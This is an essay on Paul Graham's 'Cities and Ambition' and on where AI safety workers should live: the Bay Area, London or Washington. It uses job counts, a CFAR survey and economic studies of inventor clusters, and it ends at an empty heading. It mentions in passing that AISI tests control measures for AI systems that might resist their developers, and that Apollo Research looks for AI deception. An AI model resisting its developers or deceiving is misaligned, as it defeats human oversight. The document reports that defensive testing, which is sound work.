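# Paul Graham's "Cities and Ambition" and where to live for a career in AI safety

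## What does "Cities and Ambition" argue?

"Cities and Ambition" is an essay about how the place people live affects what they try to do with their lives. Paul Graham (2008) published it on his website in May 2008, while he was living in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Graham is a programmer and investor who co-founded Y Combinator in 2005. The company gives new startups some money and a few months of intensive advice. It did not move to Silicon Valley until 2009, as Farrell notes in *Silicon Valley’s Reading List Reveals Its Political Ambitions*.

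AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It includes technical work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and political work on AI governance, which concerns the laws, institutions and company rules that control how AI is built and used. Graham doesn't mention AI safety in the essay, but people who want to work in the field often face his question about where to live, since they have to decide whether to move to the San Francisco Bay Area, London or Washington. Some of them cite him.

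Graham argues, roughly, that ambitious people gather in a few places, that the people in each place admire one thing above all others, and that hardly anyone can live among them for long without being affected. So the choice of where to live deserves careful thought.

### The messages

Graham uses a city's "message" to mean what its people admire, and so what living there pushes a resident to want. He says openly which places he knew well.

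| Place | The message, as Graham heard it in 2008 | How well he knew the place |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Be richer | Lived there several years |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | Be smarter | Lived there several years |
| Silicon Valley | Be more powerful | Lived there several years |
| Berkeley | Live better | Had tried living there a couple of years before |
| San Francisco | Live better, for now | Does not say |
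| Paris | Do things with style | Lived there "for a bit" the year before |
| Los Angeles | Be famous, or know people who are | Not long enough to be sure |
| Washington | Be an insider; what counts is whom you know | Not long enough to be sure |
| London | Very faintly, be more aristocratic; also, be hip | Does not say |

Washington and London, two of the three places that matter most for an AI safety career, are therefore among those Graham had the least evidence about.

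Graham distinguishes New York from Silicon Valley, although the two sound alike in this scheme. He thought New Yorkers would be impressed by a billion dollars even if the owner had inherited it, but that few people in the Valley would care. People there paid attention to Google's founders because they controlled a company that affected nearly everyone. Graham uses "power" to mean this effect on the world.

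The physicist Steve Hsu (2008), in *Paul Graham on cities*, broadly agreed with the essay but thought Graham was looking at Silicon Valley too much like a venture capitalist. Hsu wrote that for many of the engineers and founders there, the message is to build something cool. He added that after some ups and downs, most of them also want more power, but as a means of getting deserving technology funded. One of his readers, who had worked at a laser startup, similarly complained that plenty of people in the Valley just liked making physical things and didn't want to found the next Facebook.

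Hsu's version seems at least as plausible as Graham's, and the two are closer if "power" means effect on the world. But there is no obvious way to settle which is right, because both men were reporting an impression of a very large number of people. Under the same post, a former Berkeley resident said that the city's real message was to conform, and Hsu replied that this was out of date and that Graham had Berkeley right. People who have lived in the same small city disagree about what it admires, so a newcomer has reason to treat any one-line summary of it as tentative.

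### How a place is supposed to change someone

Graham says residents pick up most of a city's message by accident, without seeking it out or being able to shut it out. Walking through Cambridge at dusk, he could see shelves of promising books through the windows, while in Palo Alto, next to Stanford University, he saw the blue glow of televisions. A friend who had moved to Silicon Valley in the late 1990s told him that the worst thing about it was the poor quality of the eavesdropping. He thought this was eccentric at the time but later agreed, because overheard conversations tell people what sort of company they are in.

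Graham thinks a city influences people mostly by discouraging them. Many people are strong enough to refuse to do something merely because everyone around them does it, he argues, but far fewer can keep working on something that no one nearby cares about. He compares this to the way people work harder to avoid losing a dollar than to gain one. So in the wrong city, quietly giving up one's own ambition is a greater danger than adopting the city's.

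He argues that each place favours one ambition because admiration is zero-sum, so the more a city admires financiers, the less it admires professors. Professors in New York and the Bay Area are second-class citizens, he says, until they start hedge funds or startups respectively. Cambridge leads in ideas because nothing there ranks above them. He also doubted that New York could rival Silicon Valley as a startup centre, because a founder there would always rank below someone with more money.

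This is the weakest step in the argument. A city of eight million people contains many social circles, and a person can spend years in one without caring whom the others admire. Graham partly concedes this when he says that he is really talking about collections of people, and that Cambridge is only part of a city while Silicon Valley isn't one. If groups rather than cities send the messages, then a few hundred people in Berkeley who all care about one problem could send their own, whatever the rest of Berkeley admires.

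Great cities also offer a more practical benefit, which Graham describes as "an audience, and a funnel for peers". The audience is people who care about the kind of work someone does, and the funnel is the large flow of newcomers from whom that person can pick collaborators.

A good part of Graham's explanation, though, is about who chooses to live in a city, not how the city changes them. He had expected Berkeley to be Cambridge with good weather, but after living there he decided that the good weather was the problem, because a pleasant place attracts people who mainly want a pleasant life. Cambridge was expensive and somewhat grubby, so those who lived there wanted to be near the smartest people badly enough to put up with it. This selection effect is compatible with the city also changing people once they arrive, but evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other.

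### The Forbes 400

Graham notes that in 1982, when *Forbes* magazine first listed the 400 richest Americans, 81 of them lived in New York and 56 in California. By 2007, New York had 73 and California had 88. He takes this to mean that power over an important new technology eventually turns into money, so people who chase power get the money sooner than people who chase money, the ambition he associates with New York.

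The shift is real, but it came mostly from California's growth. New York lost eight names in 25 years while California gained 32, and if New York had kept all 81, the ratio would still have fallen to 0.92. The figures are consistent with a huge new industry growing up in California, but they don't show why it grew there. What the locals admired is only one possible reason. The figures also count where rich people live, which may not be where they did the work. One of Hsu's readers suggested comparing venture capital totals instead, which would have measured startups directly.

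(There is a second, less solemn statistic in the essay's notes. Graham proposed judging a city's promise as a technology centre by how many restaurants still made men wear jackets. The Zagat guide had 20 in Paris, 13 in New York, 8 in London and, after he telephoned one to check, none in San Francisco.)

### The Milanese Leonardo

The historical argument carries most of the weight. It first appeared six years earlier, when Graham (2002), in *Taste for Makers*, was discussing good design, and the two versions together come to something like this:

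1. Practically every fifteenth-century Italian painter that people have heard of was from Florence.
2. Milan was just as big.
3. Florentines had no better genes. If they had, Florence would still be turning out great artists, and it isn't.
4. So someone with Leonardo's natural ability was probably born in Milan too, and nobody has heard of him.
5. What stopped him must have been his surroundings.
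6. If surroundings could stop a Leonardo, they can stop you.

The opening premise, that practically every famous fifteenth-century Italian painter came from Florence, is too strong. Andrea Mantegna came from near Padua and Giovanni Bellini from Venice. Fame is also a slightly biased measure, because the book that did most to establish these artists' reputations was by Giorgio Vasari, a Tuscan who worked for the Medici. Still, Florence produced far more than its share of famous painters, and the argument holds if "practically every" becomes "a surprising number".

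A more serious problem is that the premise about genes ignores migration. Even if babies in the two cities were equally gifted, talented boys may have moved to Florence because the workshops and commissions were there. Florence would then have ended up with a surplus of great painters even if it taught them no better than Milan would have. Leonardo came from Vinci, a small town in Florentine territory, and trained in Florence, so he could count as evidence that the city attracted talent or that it developed it. He was also a Milanese painter for part of the fifteenth century. According to Museo Galileo's *Leonardo the reader*, he was in Milan by 1482, and he went on to paint *The Last Supper* there. Graham could fairly answer that Florence had already formed him by then, but the list of famous names can't show whether it did. Testing that would require comparing similar people who moved and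 who stayed, as some economists have since tried to do.

It is also unclear which part of the surroundings mattered. In 2002 Graham said that nothing was more powerful than a community of talented people working on related problems, and he put Florence beside the Bauhaus, the Manhattan Project and the research centre Xerox PARC. In 2008 he shifted his emphasis to encouragement and what people admire. When the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) interviewed him, Graham said instead that Florence had been the New York of 1450, the most progressive city of its day, with no special feeling for art. Cowen asked whether the Medici or the competitions run by the guilds deserved the credit, and Graham said he had no idea. Rich patrons might explain much of Florence's success, in which case its example would be a poor reason to advise anyone to move to a city for the conversation.

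The Florentine example also fits Graham's argument poorly because painters there usually entered a workshop as boys, while Graham says it doesn't matter where people grow up, or even where they go to college. His example of the Impressionists is more useful to an adult wondering whether to move, because they changed cities as adults. They came from all over France (Pissarro from the Caribbean), spent their decisive years together in Paris and died all over France. But the example leaves out the painters who also moved to Paris and didn't succeed.

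### Who can ignore the advice

People who share the essay tend to remember the parts about New York and Cambridge, but much of its second half covers major exceptions to its argument.

Graham argues that people don't have to live in a great city to do great work. In mathematics or physics, a department with the right colleagues is enough, and it could be in Los Alamos, New Mexico. Peers are the only audience that matters in these fields, and ability is easy enough to judge that hiring and admissions committees can do it reliably, so the good people are already gathered in known places. In art, writing and technology, the best people are scattered because talent is harder to judge and customers pay for the work. Anyone looking for them needs the large number of people a great city attracts.

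AI safety probably falls on both sides of this line. Someone proving theorems about learning algorithms may need only five good colleagues, while someone trying to change a law needs an audience of officials, who live in particular places.

"Cities and Ambition" argues that a city matters most in the early and middle years of a career, when people have to find their own problems to work on and most need peers and encouragement. Once they have found their problems and peers, they can apparently leave, so the essay comes closer to recommending some years in the right city than a permanent move there.

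Graham says you have to live in a city to learn what message it sends, or whether it still sends one, and his own experience supports this. Graham (2021) describes studying computer science at Harvard, then painting in Providence and Florence, then moving to New York in 1993 because that was supposed to be where the artists were. At the academy in Florence, hardly anyone but him painted the model, and he says in "Cities and Ambition" that he had arrived 450 years too late. New York excited him at first, and it took him a long while to see that he wasn't like the people there. He recommends trying several places if you are unsure what to work on, as he thinks most ambitious young people are. That is sensible, though it is easier to follow for a single 25-year-old with a passport that makes moving abroad easy than for most others. Graham (2007) had acknowledged some of this a year before the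 essay, writing that startups do better in a hub, all else being equal, but that other considerations can outweigh the benefit of moving, and that he was not telling founders with families to uproot them.

Graham also considered whether the internet would make it unimportant where people live, since a person's most important community might one day be virtual. He wrote that he wouldn't bet on it, because the physical world is "very high bandwidth" and some of the ways a city affects people are subtle. He offered this as a hunch in 2008, before most office workers had ever been on a video call.

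### San Francisco, and what Graham has said since

Graham made a forecast that can be checked. He said that if enough good startups chose San Francisco, Silicon Valley's centre of gravity would move there and the city's message would change. In 2008 that message was to live better, and he was suspicious of startups that chose the city. During the dot-com bubble, choosing it had been a predictor of failure, a self-indulgence like buying expensive office furniture.

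The startups did go. Graham (2016), in *How to Make Pittsburgh a Startup Hub*, put the shift about five years earlier: Google and Facebook were down on the peninsula, and the next generation of big winners were all in the city. He is not the only witness. CityLab (2013) recalled research from the 1980s that had found no urban centre of venture-backed technology anywhere, only suburban belts like Silicon Valley and Boston's Route 128, and pointed to newer studies showing a move into San Francisco, New York, London and other cities. (New York's place on that list counts mildly against the idea that founders could not thrive among financiers, although it has not overtaken the Valley.)

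The message seems to have changed, though this is harder to establish. Arena Magazine's *San Francisco Strikes Back* describes the home of OpenAI and Anthropic as a city whose clear message to new arrivals is to build the future or go home. This is one enthusiastic local's impression, and it sounds more like Hsu's Valley than Graham's. The forecast was also fairly safe, because if a place's message is what its people admire, moving the people moves the message almost by definition.

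The reason for the move goes against the essay. In 2008 Graham counted pleasantness against Berkeley because he thought it attracts unambitious people. But by his 2016 account, programmers in their late twenties wanted to live in a real city instead of dull suburbs, and founders who would have preferred the Valley followed them because they feared losing the competition for staff. Within a few years of the essay, a taste for pleasant city life had shifted the Valley's centre to San Francisco, even though Google and Facebook stayed where they were.

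In his later remarks, Graham talks less about the messages cities send and more about chance meetings. CNNMoney (2011) reported him telling New York entrepreneurs that Facebook had needed Sean Parker, its first president, who ran into Mark Zuckerberg on a street in Palo Alto, and that such meetings don't happen without density. By the time of the Cowen interview, he had a home in the English countryside, which is consistent with his view that people can leave. Asked in that interview how to make people more ambitious, he called a critical mass of like-minded people "a big thing" but said he didn't think it was the main one. He said there is also a skill to showing people how their idea could be bigger.

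His most recent statement is *Should you move to Silicon Valley?* (2026), a talk to founders in Stockholm. In the transcript, published under the name of Y Combinator (2026), he says that every intense pursuit has one centre, and that ambitious people should go there but may come home after a while. He says they will find better peers there and have more unplanned meetings, though he admits he can't fully explain why those meetings are valuable. Newcomers can also measure themselves against people who have succeeded, and find that the standard is high but within reach. One of his examples is Göttingen for mathematics in 1900, which seems to conflict slightly with his older claim that mathematicians can work anywhere, unless Göttingen counts simply as the department with the right colleagues.

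This time he also gave a figure, saying that startups that go home after Y Combinator's programme are about half as likely to become unicorns (companies worth a billion dollars or more) as those that stay. He told the audience not to read too much into it. More confident and determined founders are more likely to move countries, and Bay Area investors pay higher prices for the same company, so some of the gap would exist even if being there didn't help anyone's work. He added that the best way to spend a few months in Silicon Valley was to join Y Combinator, and admitted that this would sound self-serving.

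## Why are people told to move to the Bay Area, London or Washington?

Few of the people who give this advice cite Graham. The clearest case of someone using his essay this way is an exchange about Boston, though not about any of these three places, on LessWrong, the website around which the rationalist community, a network of people interested in reasoning and AI, grew up. One commenter quoted Graham's praise of Cambridge at length and called the essay "quite relevant" to where rationalists should want to live. Another liked the framework but thought it "mostly bunk", because anyone could assign each city a different message by picking another subculture and other examples.

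Only two other explicit citations of Graham's essay were found in the debate about these cities. One is in an essay about San Francisco by an organiser of AI safety courses in Australia, which came second in a competition run by the funding platform Manifund. The other is by Tanner Greer, who writes about Washington but not AI safety. So there is little sign that Graham's essay has persuaded anyone to move. The usual advice resembles his reasoning in places, but the people giving it mostly cite jobs, colleagues and money.

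The advice is common enough to appear in job adverts. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that advises people on careers, was hiring for its own headhunting team in August 2026, and for one post it preferred London, the Bay Area or Washington, with remote work possible. Its list of hubs, which Brobin (2025), in *Are there any EA hubs that are both warm and sunny?*, quoted, also includes Oxford, Cambridge and Boston, and recommends Washington "especially for US policy". (Brobin wanted summer clothes and blue skies all year. Graham, who blamed Berkeley's weather for its lack of ambition, might have advised against it.)

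### How Berkeley became the centre

Several of the organisations that made the Bay Area a hub started elsewhere. ES and Vaidehi, two local organisers who wrote a newcomers' guide to Berkeley in 2022, at first attributed the area's importance to "founders' effects". A reader pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, began in Georgia, the charity evaluator GiveWell in New York, and LessWrong as a remote collaboration. MIRI and GiveWell had moved to be closer to their funders, so the reader suggested "funders' effects" instead, and the guide now mentions both.

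Other groups followed, and by 2022 Berkeley had an AI safety centre at the university, the alignment nonprofit Redwood Research, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. It also had many followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Many AI safety workers came from this movement.

The pandemic gave all these people an unusual chance to leave. In 2020 most of their group houses had emptied or dissolved, and a post on LessWrong invited proposals for somewhere better. Its author noted that the usual candidates included New York, Prague, Blackpool, a castle, and wherever the speaker was from. MIRI was also considering a move, and its staff were discussing the quality of government, air quality, housing costs and the risk of political violence or nuclear attack. Its main options were the Toronto area and rural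 New Hampshire, within a couple of hours' drive of Boston.

Six weeks later the same author, a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity, summed up the debate in *Location Discussion Takeaways* and recommended that everyone stay in the Bay Area. The argument went roughly like this:

1. At least 400 rationalists had lived in the Bay before the pandemic. (This was an estimate from the number of group houses, and nearly 300 tickets sold for a winter solstice event suggested that it was, if anything, low.)
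2. Being near each other helped them work. The author and Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, had each worked at four organisations in the community, and Habryka thought it very unlikely that he would have revived the site if he hadn't known one of his collaborators socially.
3. These people were so connected that a large group couldn't leave without disrupting the rest.
4. Few would follow MIRI to a remote place. The author's household went through all the rationalists they knew and could think of five who might go to New Hampshire.
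5. A place with a single employer would also trap people. Someone who left MIRI in Berkeley could find another well-paid job without losing their friends.

If California became impossible, the author preferred Boston and then Oxford, though jobs and visas limited the choice. The author put California first despite expecting to dislike living in the Bay Area more than the average member did, and would have moved everyone to Oxford if magic could do it.

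The argument makes a good case that people would lose a lot by leaving Berkeley, but it doesn't show that Berkeley was a good place to gather. If the same 400 people had lived in Oxford, most of the same reasoning would have told them to stay there. The author also conceded that groups in other cities might be stronger if Berkeley hadn't drawn people away from them. Another participant had no doubt that existing rationalists would be happier elsewhere, but thought the Bay was better for getting things done. This participant argued that a top programmer is easier to attract there than to Montevideo or Blackpool, a reason that depends on the place and not just on who already lives there.

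MIRI stayed in the Bay Area. According to a comment on *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, it also considered Bellingham, in Washington State, to save money, but quietly gave up because the established community mattered too much. The post argued that nobody had chosen the Bay and Oxford as hubs strategically, and that new effective altruist projects should consider the US East Coast, which has more top universities and is closer to policymakers. But it made an exception for AI work, which could stay in the Bay. Several readers thought this conceded the main point, because they considered AI the most important problem. Another reader doubted the exception too, because DeepMind was mostly in London and one ranking of the top 20 universities for AI research included only Stanford from the Bay Area, compared with five universities on the East Coast and seven in China.

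### "Come to the Bay"

By 2022, effective altruists in Berkeley often told promising newcomers to come to the Bay for the summer without explaining what they would do there. One newcomer who went wrote a post on the Effective Altruism Forum to explain it to others. The post doesn't mention Graham, but parts of it read like an application of his essay.

The most concrete benefit was information that people hadn't written down: who was working on what, which projects needed staff, what it took to be hired, and where researchers disagreed. The author had planned to become an alignment researcher without realising that groups such as MIRI and Anthropic had such different premises that, on some views of the problem, most of the work on a given agenda would be useless. Learning this over a few lunches could plausibly save someone a year.

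A visitor who ran into a senior researcher in a shared office also had some credibility already, because the researcher knew that the visitor had been allowed in. The author was more motivated too, and chose to work more than ever before.

The effects most like those Graham described were changes in what seemed normal. A person might decide that an hour of their time was worth $100 but still feel that it was worth $20, and living among people who acted on the higher figure would change that feeling. Meeting people who had started ambitious projects had a similar effect, because they turned out to be less competent than they looked from a distance. Graham made much the same point about Silicon Valley in a 2026 talk to startup founders.

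A year later the author added corrections to the top of the post, calling it overconfident. Much of the trip's value had depended on having a good office, on what the author did each day, and on being outgoing, and people without these often got much less from it. The author added that perhaps as many visitors disliked the Bay as liked it, and that they commonly complained about the gender ratio, the lack of variety and the risk of an echo chamber. The author also hadn't compared the Bay with London, Oxford or Cambridge, which were good alternatives in many ways.

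Several of the benefits came through offices. ES and Vaidehi described two main offices in 2022, Lightcone and Constellation. About 140 people had access to Lightcone, and about 40 used it in a given week. Constellation, run by Redwood, was even harder to get into and mostly hosted staff from established organisations. The admission criteria weren't always clear, and rejected applicants might never learn why they were turned down. So someone could move to Berkeley, pay Berkeley rent and still miss the benefits that came through these offices.

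A critic commenting on the 2022 post went further, saying that if "EA" were replaced with the name of any other scene with a status hierarchy, the post would be a generic guide to social climbing, with advice to seek out the cool people, get into their parties and learn to signal. The critic didn't think this was always bad, but said it could take time from building things or learning the mathematics needed to understand AI agents. The post's author partly agreed, saying that knowing people was the work for a community organiser, but less so for a technical researcher.

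I would be tempted to call this a draw, except that the critic's point also applies to the evidence.

Newcomers who advanced their careers in the Bay Area are likely to report that it was good for them, while those who never got into the offices have less reason to write a post about their experience.

Even the people who built one of the offices came to doubt it. In messages published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka gave FTX as the obvious example of how community-building can do harm. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had funded many effective altruist projects before it collapsed in 2022. Habryka thought its attitude to honesty was close to typical of the wider scene, though he stressed that he wasn't confident.

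### Berkeley and San Francisco

For AI safety work, "the Bay" means Berkeley and San Francisco, which are about 45 minutes apart. Most of the independent safety groups settled in Berkeley, while OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco. One LessWrong commenter who had lived in both found more committed rationalists in Berkeley but much more ambition and energy in San Francisco.

This is a problem for anyone who moves to the Bay to be near the people building AI. The Manifund competition asked entrants why San Francisco's safety scene was so weak when the race to build AI was happening there. The Australian organiser suggested in an entry that good organisers soon leave for other projects, and that there is too much competition from other events. Someone replied that the staff of different AI companies don't mix much, partly because some people in AI safety are openly hostile to them.

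Mox, a shared workspace and events venue in San Francisco, has been trying to bring AI company staff and safety people together. In its planning note for 2026, it proposed happy hours, workshops and karaoke for them, but also considered making the city a base for independent critics of the companies, including protest organisers. One venue would probably struggle to do both well. Mox had hoped that company employees would use it on nights and weekends, but admitted that this wasn't going well. Its building is in a run-down area and too far to walk from many of the companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, was considering offices very close to the companies instead.

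The Australian organiser cited "Cities and Ambition" for the claim that concentrated talent is worth more than scattered talent. Graham tells people to choose a city whose message suits them, but the organiser wanted to change San Francisco's message through large professional talks for people who might never work in AI safety. The organiser's reason was that what people in San Francisco believe will affect how they build AI. That is a reason to send organisers there, even if a researcher would be better off in Berkeley.

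### London

In London, Google DeepMind does alignment research, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models and studies how to make them safe. Of 386 public-sector openings in AI safety and security on one large job board between March 2023 and March 2026, 215 were at AISI. A third of the AISI openings called for software engineering, compared with about an eighth of those at other public bodies, so a programmer who wants to work for a government has an unusually good chance in London.

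Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote a first-hand account, *Reflections on AISI*, in May 2026 as he prepared to leave his post as chief scientist. He had argued earlier, in *Why I joined AISI*, that coordination was important and too few people were working on it.

At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on narrow technical questions, mainly safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. By the end he spent 80% of it on broad questions across the institute's teams. Within days of arriving he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. Some of his colleagues test the safeguards on companies' models by attacking them. When no company had yet deployed defences, as in early research on controlling AI systems that might resist their developers,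 one team simulated them and another tried to break them.

Irving expected to give up technical research when he left DeepMind, and now calls that expectation "a bad take". He thinks safety teams inside companies work on a fairly narrow set of strategies, and that independent groups can try others. He also says AISI's research informs government decisions, often behind the scenes. Readers can't easily check that claim, and he was recruiting his successor at the time. But he had worked at two of the leading companies, so he could compare AISI with them.

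He is moving back to the Bay Area for family reasons and will start an alignment nonprofit there, so his move is not a judgment on London.

London also has smaller organisations. Apollo Research looks for deception in AI systems, the Centre for the Governance of AI studies policy, and programmes such as ARENA and LASR Labs train newcomers to technical work. The London Initiative for Safe AI has housed several such groups in a shared office, where trainees can pick up some of the lunchtime information that visitors go to Berkeley for. People can also move between a company, the government and a nonprofit without leaving the city, as Irving did when he went from DeepMind to AISI. These reasons to live in London have little to do with the faintly aristocratic message that Graham heard there.

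### Washington

The case for Washington is the simplest of the three. Members of Congress, their staff and federal agency officials work there, and people who work on AI governance in the city are trying to influence them. Many of the think tanks that supply these policymakers with ideas are there too. Even organisations with headquarters elsewhere hire in Washington. In early 2026, listings on *Jobs*, an AI safety job board, included a national security specialist for Apollo, a lobbyist focused on the Senate for the AI Policy Network, and a national security policy lead for Anthropic, who could work in either San Francisco or Washington.

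It is less obvious what sort of person does well in Washington. In *Washington DC is Not a Popularity Contest*, published on The Scholar's Stage, Greer rejected Graham's view that the city mainly admires insiders. He argued that ambitious people there want influence, and care about access mainly as a way to get it.

Greer has a good explanation of how Graham could have got this wrong. Outsiders usually visit Washington to meet someone powerful, so they mostly notice access, and locals are happy to sell it to them. Among themselves, though, the analysts, staffers and officials admire the person whose phrase ends up in a speech or whose memo changes a regulation. Their hero is George Kennan, the diplomat who, according to legend, shaped American policy towards the Soviet Union with one memo and one essay.

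A shy expert on AI chip security should probably avoid Washington if Graham is right about it, but might do rather well there if Greer is right, because legislators and regulators call on people who know one narrow subject better than almost anyone else. Greer's reading is more convincing because it explains why Washington has so many of these specialists. It is still one writer's impression, though, and knowing the right people presumably helps an expert get the call.

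He also describes two drawbacks. Influence is very hard to measure, so think tanks count their mentions in the media, which may have little to do with their effect on policy. People in Washington also put far more effort into changing how others think about a problem than into acting on it. They usually have to wait until they are old to manage anything large. A person who needs to see results may find the work frustrating even if it is going well.

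### Where the vacancies are

In *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a job seeker complained that most openings required a move to one of those places. One reader answered that AI might be the most consequential thing in human history, and wondered why people who believed this wouldn't relocate. Another countered that if the problem is that important, employers should be more willing to hire people who can't move. A third checked the 80,000 Hours job board, where 61 of 112 openings in AI safety and policy were in San Francisco, 16 in London and 35 elsewhere or remote.

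That count is now out of date. The table below uses two sources from 2026, though neither covers every job. The first column counts only the full-time posts in AI safety or AI policy on *Jobs*, by city. The second adds up the openings that 80,000 Hours showed for employers in AI safety and policy, by the region where each employer hires.

| Place | Posts by city, 23 February to 6 March 2026 | Openings by employer's region, 11 November 2026 |
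|---|---|---|
| Bay Area (second column: US West Coast) | 19 | 94 |
| London (second column: UK) | 4 | 49 |
| Washington (second column: US East Coast) | 4 | 15 |
| Remote | 7 | 15 |
| Elsewhere, several regions or no region given | 12 | 101 |
| Total | 46 | 274 |

The Bay Area leads in both columns, but the size of its lead depends partly on one employer and on how jobs with more than one possible location are counted. Seven of its 19 posts in the first column were at one nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, and three others could be done from New York or Washington. In the second column, 93 of the 101 openings in the last group were at employers or programmes with more than one region, usually including the West Coast. Thirty-seven of those 93 were at employers that hire both remotely and in particular regions, so the count of 15 remote openings is a minimum.

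The British figure is also rough, because Google DeepMind accounts for 28 of the 49 openings and also advertises alignment jobs in San Francisco, Mountain View and New York. The page has no separate number for AISI, and the government totals for both countries include some work on biological risks.

AI jobs in general are distributed differently. In April, 48% of AI engineering roles were in the Bay Area, about 6% were in London and 12% were remote, according to *AI Hiring Geography* (unitedideas, 2026). Washington had 39 roles, less than 1% of the total, whereas five of the 46 safety and policy posts in the first column listed it as a location.

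## Does living in a hub make people's work better?

Living in a hub probably improves some people's work, especially young people who are just getting started in a field. But the benefit is smaller and less certain than it looks when you compare people in hubs with everyone else. That comparison mixes an agglomeration effect, the gain in productivity that people get from working near others in the same field, with the selection effect that Graham ignored in his argument about the Milanese Leonardo. Most of the testimony about Berkeley also mixes the two effects.

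### A hub that adds nothing

Suppose 100 people finish a course in AI safety. Twenty of them are so able and determined that each will write five good papers in the next five years, wherever they live. The other 80 will write one each. Fifteen people from each group move to a hub, and the move has no effect on their work.

| | Movers | Stayers |
|---|---|---|
| People who will write five papers | 15 | 5 |
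| People who will write one | 15 | 65 |
| Total papers | 90 | 90 |
| Papers per person | 3.0 | 1.3 |

The movers write more than twice as many papers per person as everyone else, but the total would still be 180 papers if everyone moved to the hub. A visitor to the hub's offices would find them full of productive people, and the movers might credit the hub for their output.

Comparing the same person before and after a move would correctly show no change in this example. But the comparison can mislead, because people don't move at random times. Someone with a half-finished result has a good reason to go where the audience is, and might have published it without moving. The better studies therefore use moves, or losses of colleagues, that had little to do with how anyone's work was going.

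Selection can also bias a simple comparison the other way. If people whose careers are stuck are the most likely to move to a hub, the hub will look less useful than it is.

### The CFAR survey

The figure that people in AI safety are most likely to come across is from the 2017 impact report of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a workshop organisation in Berkeley. CFAR (2017) asked its alumni whether its workshops had increased their positive impact on the world. Its staff then judged from the answers whether each person was now on a high-impact path, whether that path was substantially better than the old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. Of the 894 alumni, 159 met all three conditions, which CFAR counted as an "increase in expected impact".

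Of those 159, 29% had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of the others. That made moving one of the strongest predictors in the survey, along with volunteering for CFAR or going to its alumni workshops.

These percentages show how many of the alumni with an increase in expected impact had moved, but a prospective mover would want to know how many of the movers had an increase. Since about half the alumni answered, we can estimate that roughly 70% of the movers had an increase, compared with 30% of everyone else. That is a big gap, but the Bay Area may not have caused any of it.

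The main reason, which CFAR itself gave, is that people especially excited about its ideas may be more likely both to move and to do important work. Its interviews with 22 of its highest-impact alumni support this. All 12 who worked directly on AI safety had known about it before their first workshop, and for eight it was already a major focus. Staff had also recognised most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived.

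Some of the link also came from how CFAR scored people. It counted a person only if CFAR had helped change their path, and a move only if CFAR had prompted it, so anyone the workshops had strongly affected was more likely to count on both measures. Of the 159 people, 28 were in the group because they had worked with MIRI, CFAR or two related summer programmes. MIRI and CFAR were both in Berkeley, so for some of these people moving was part of taking the job.

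CFAR's measure of impact was partly a forecast. CFAR counted another 28 people because they had taken concrete steps towards a career in technical AI safety, although they had no job in the field and no record of relevant work. Donors could count if they gave an extra $5,000. CFAR also tried rating how much each person's impact had increased, and moving remained a strong predictor, but the ratings were again its staff's opinion of what would matter.

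LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area* (2020), a reference page, repeats the finding without CFAR's warning about causation. It also quotes someone who considers moving there one of the best things a person can do about existential risk. CFAR's survey shows that the people it most admired in 2017 had often moved to Berkeley, but it doesn't establish the quoted claim.

### Inventors

Economists can measure this better for inventors, because patents record names, dates and places. Until recently the most prominent estimate came from *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), which followed 109,846 American inventors. It found that inventors produced more and better patents when they moved to a city with a larger cluster in their field. Even at face value the effect was modest, since an inventor in a cluster twice as large produced only about 5% more patents.

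Wiebe (2026), a comment with the same title as Moretti's paper, undermined most of the case for that estimate. Wiebe checked Moretti's code and found serious mistakes in both tests meant to show causation.

- The first test followed inventors who changed cities, to check that promising people weren't simply choosing bigger clusters. But it didn't use the change in cluster size that came with the move. When Wiebe used it, the effect disappeared.
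- The second test was meant to deal with hidden causes, such as a local subsidy that attracts inventors and also pays for more patents. It relied on yearly changes in the number of inventors in other cities. Because Moretti hadn't sorted the data by city, the program subtracted one city's figure from another's. With the data sorted, the result was no longer statistically significant.

The American Economic Review published both the original paper and, in July 2026, Wiebe's comment. Wiebe did not rule out an effect of clusters, because the data misclassify some moves and enough of these errors could hide a real gain. But a correlation like the one that remains between cluster size and patenting would also appear in the invented example.

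Wiebe also reversed the finding about quality. In the appendix, doubling the size of a cluster is associated with about 5% fewer citations per patent. This may be because large firms in big clusters file weak patents to use in lawsuits.

(In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe explains that Coefficient Giving hired him to extend Moretti's paper, because it was the main evidence on technology clusters behind the funder's housing grants. Coefficient Giving is also one of the largest funders of AI safety. Wiebe's advice to readers is "don't update too much on this paper".)

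Another new study is more encouraging. In *Marshall meets Bartik*, Murata and Nakajima (2026) asked what happens to local inventors when a top inventor arrives. They defined top inventors as the 5% with the most patents over the previous ten years, and found 9,178 moves by them between 1977 and 2009. Top inventors may move to places that are already doing well, so they used state income taxes to identify some moves made for other reasons. If Illinois raises taxes on high earners, some inventors will leave Chicago, and a few will move to Boston for reasons unrelated to how well Boston's inventors are doing.

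One additional arrival raises local patenting by an estimated 6%. The gain was still 4% among inventors who had never shared an employer or a patent with the newcomer. This is the best evidence here for something like Graham's idea that people absorb things from a place without working with anyone in particular.

I would not use the 6% to predict what one more researcher does for Berkeley, and neither should anyone else.

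A top inventor moved to the average area in the data about once every two and a half years, whereas about 22 a year moved to the area around Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley. If each of those 22 had added 6%, together they would have more than tripled local patenting. The estimate also counts patents without accounting for their quality, and it measures how a newcomer affects the locals, while someone deciding whether to move mostly wants to know how the locals would affect them.

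### Writers and composers

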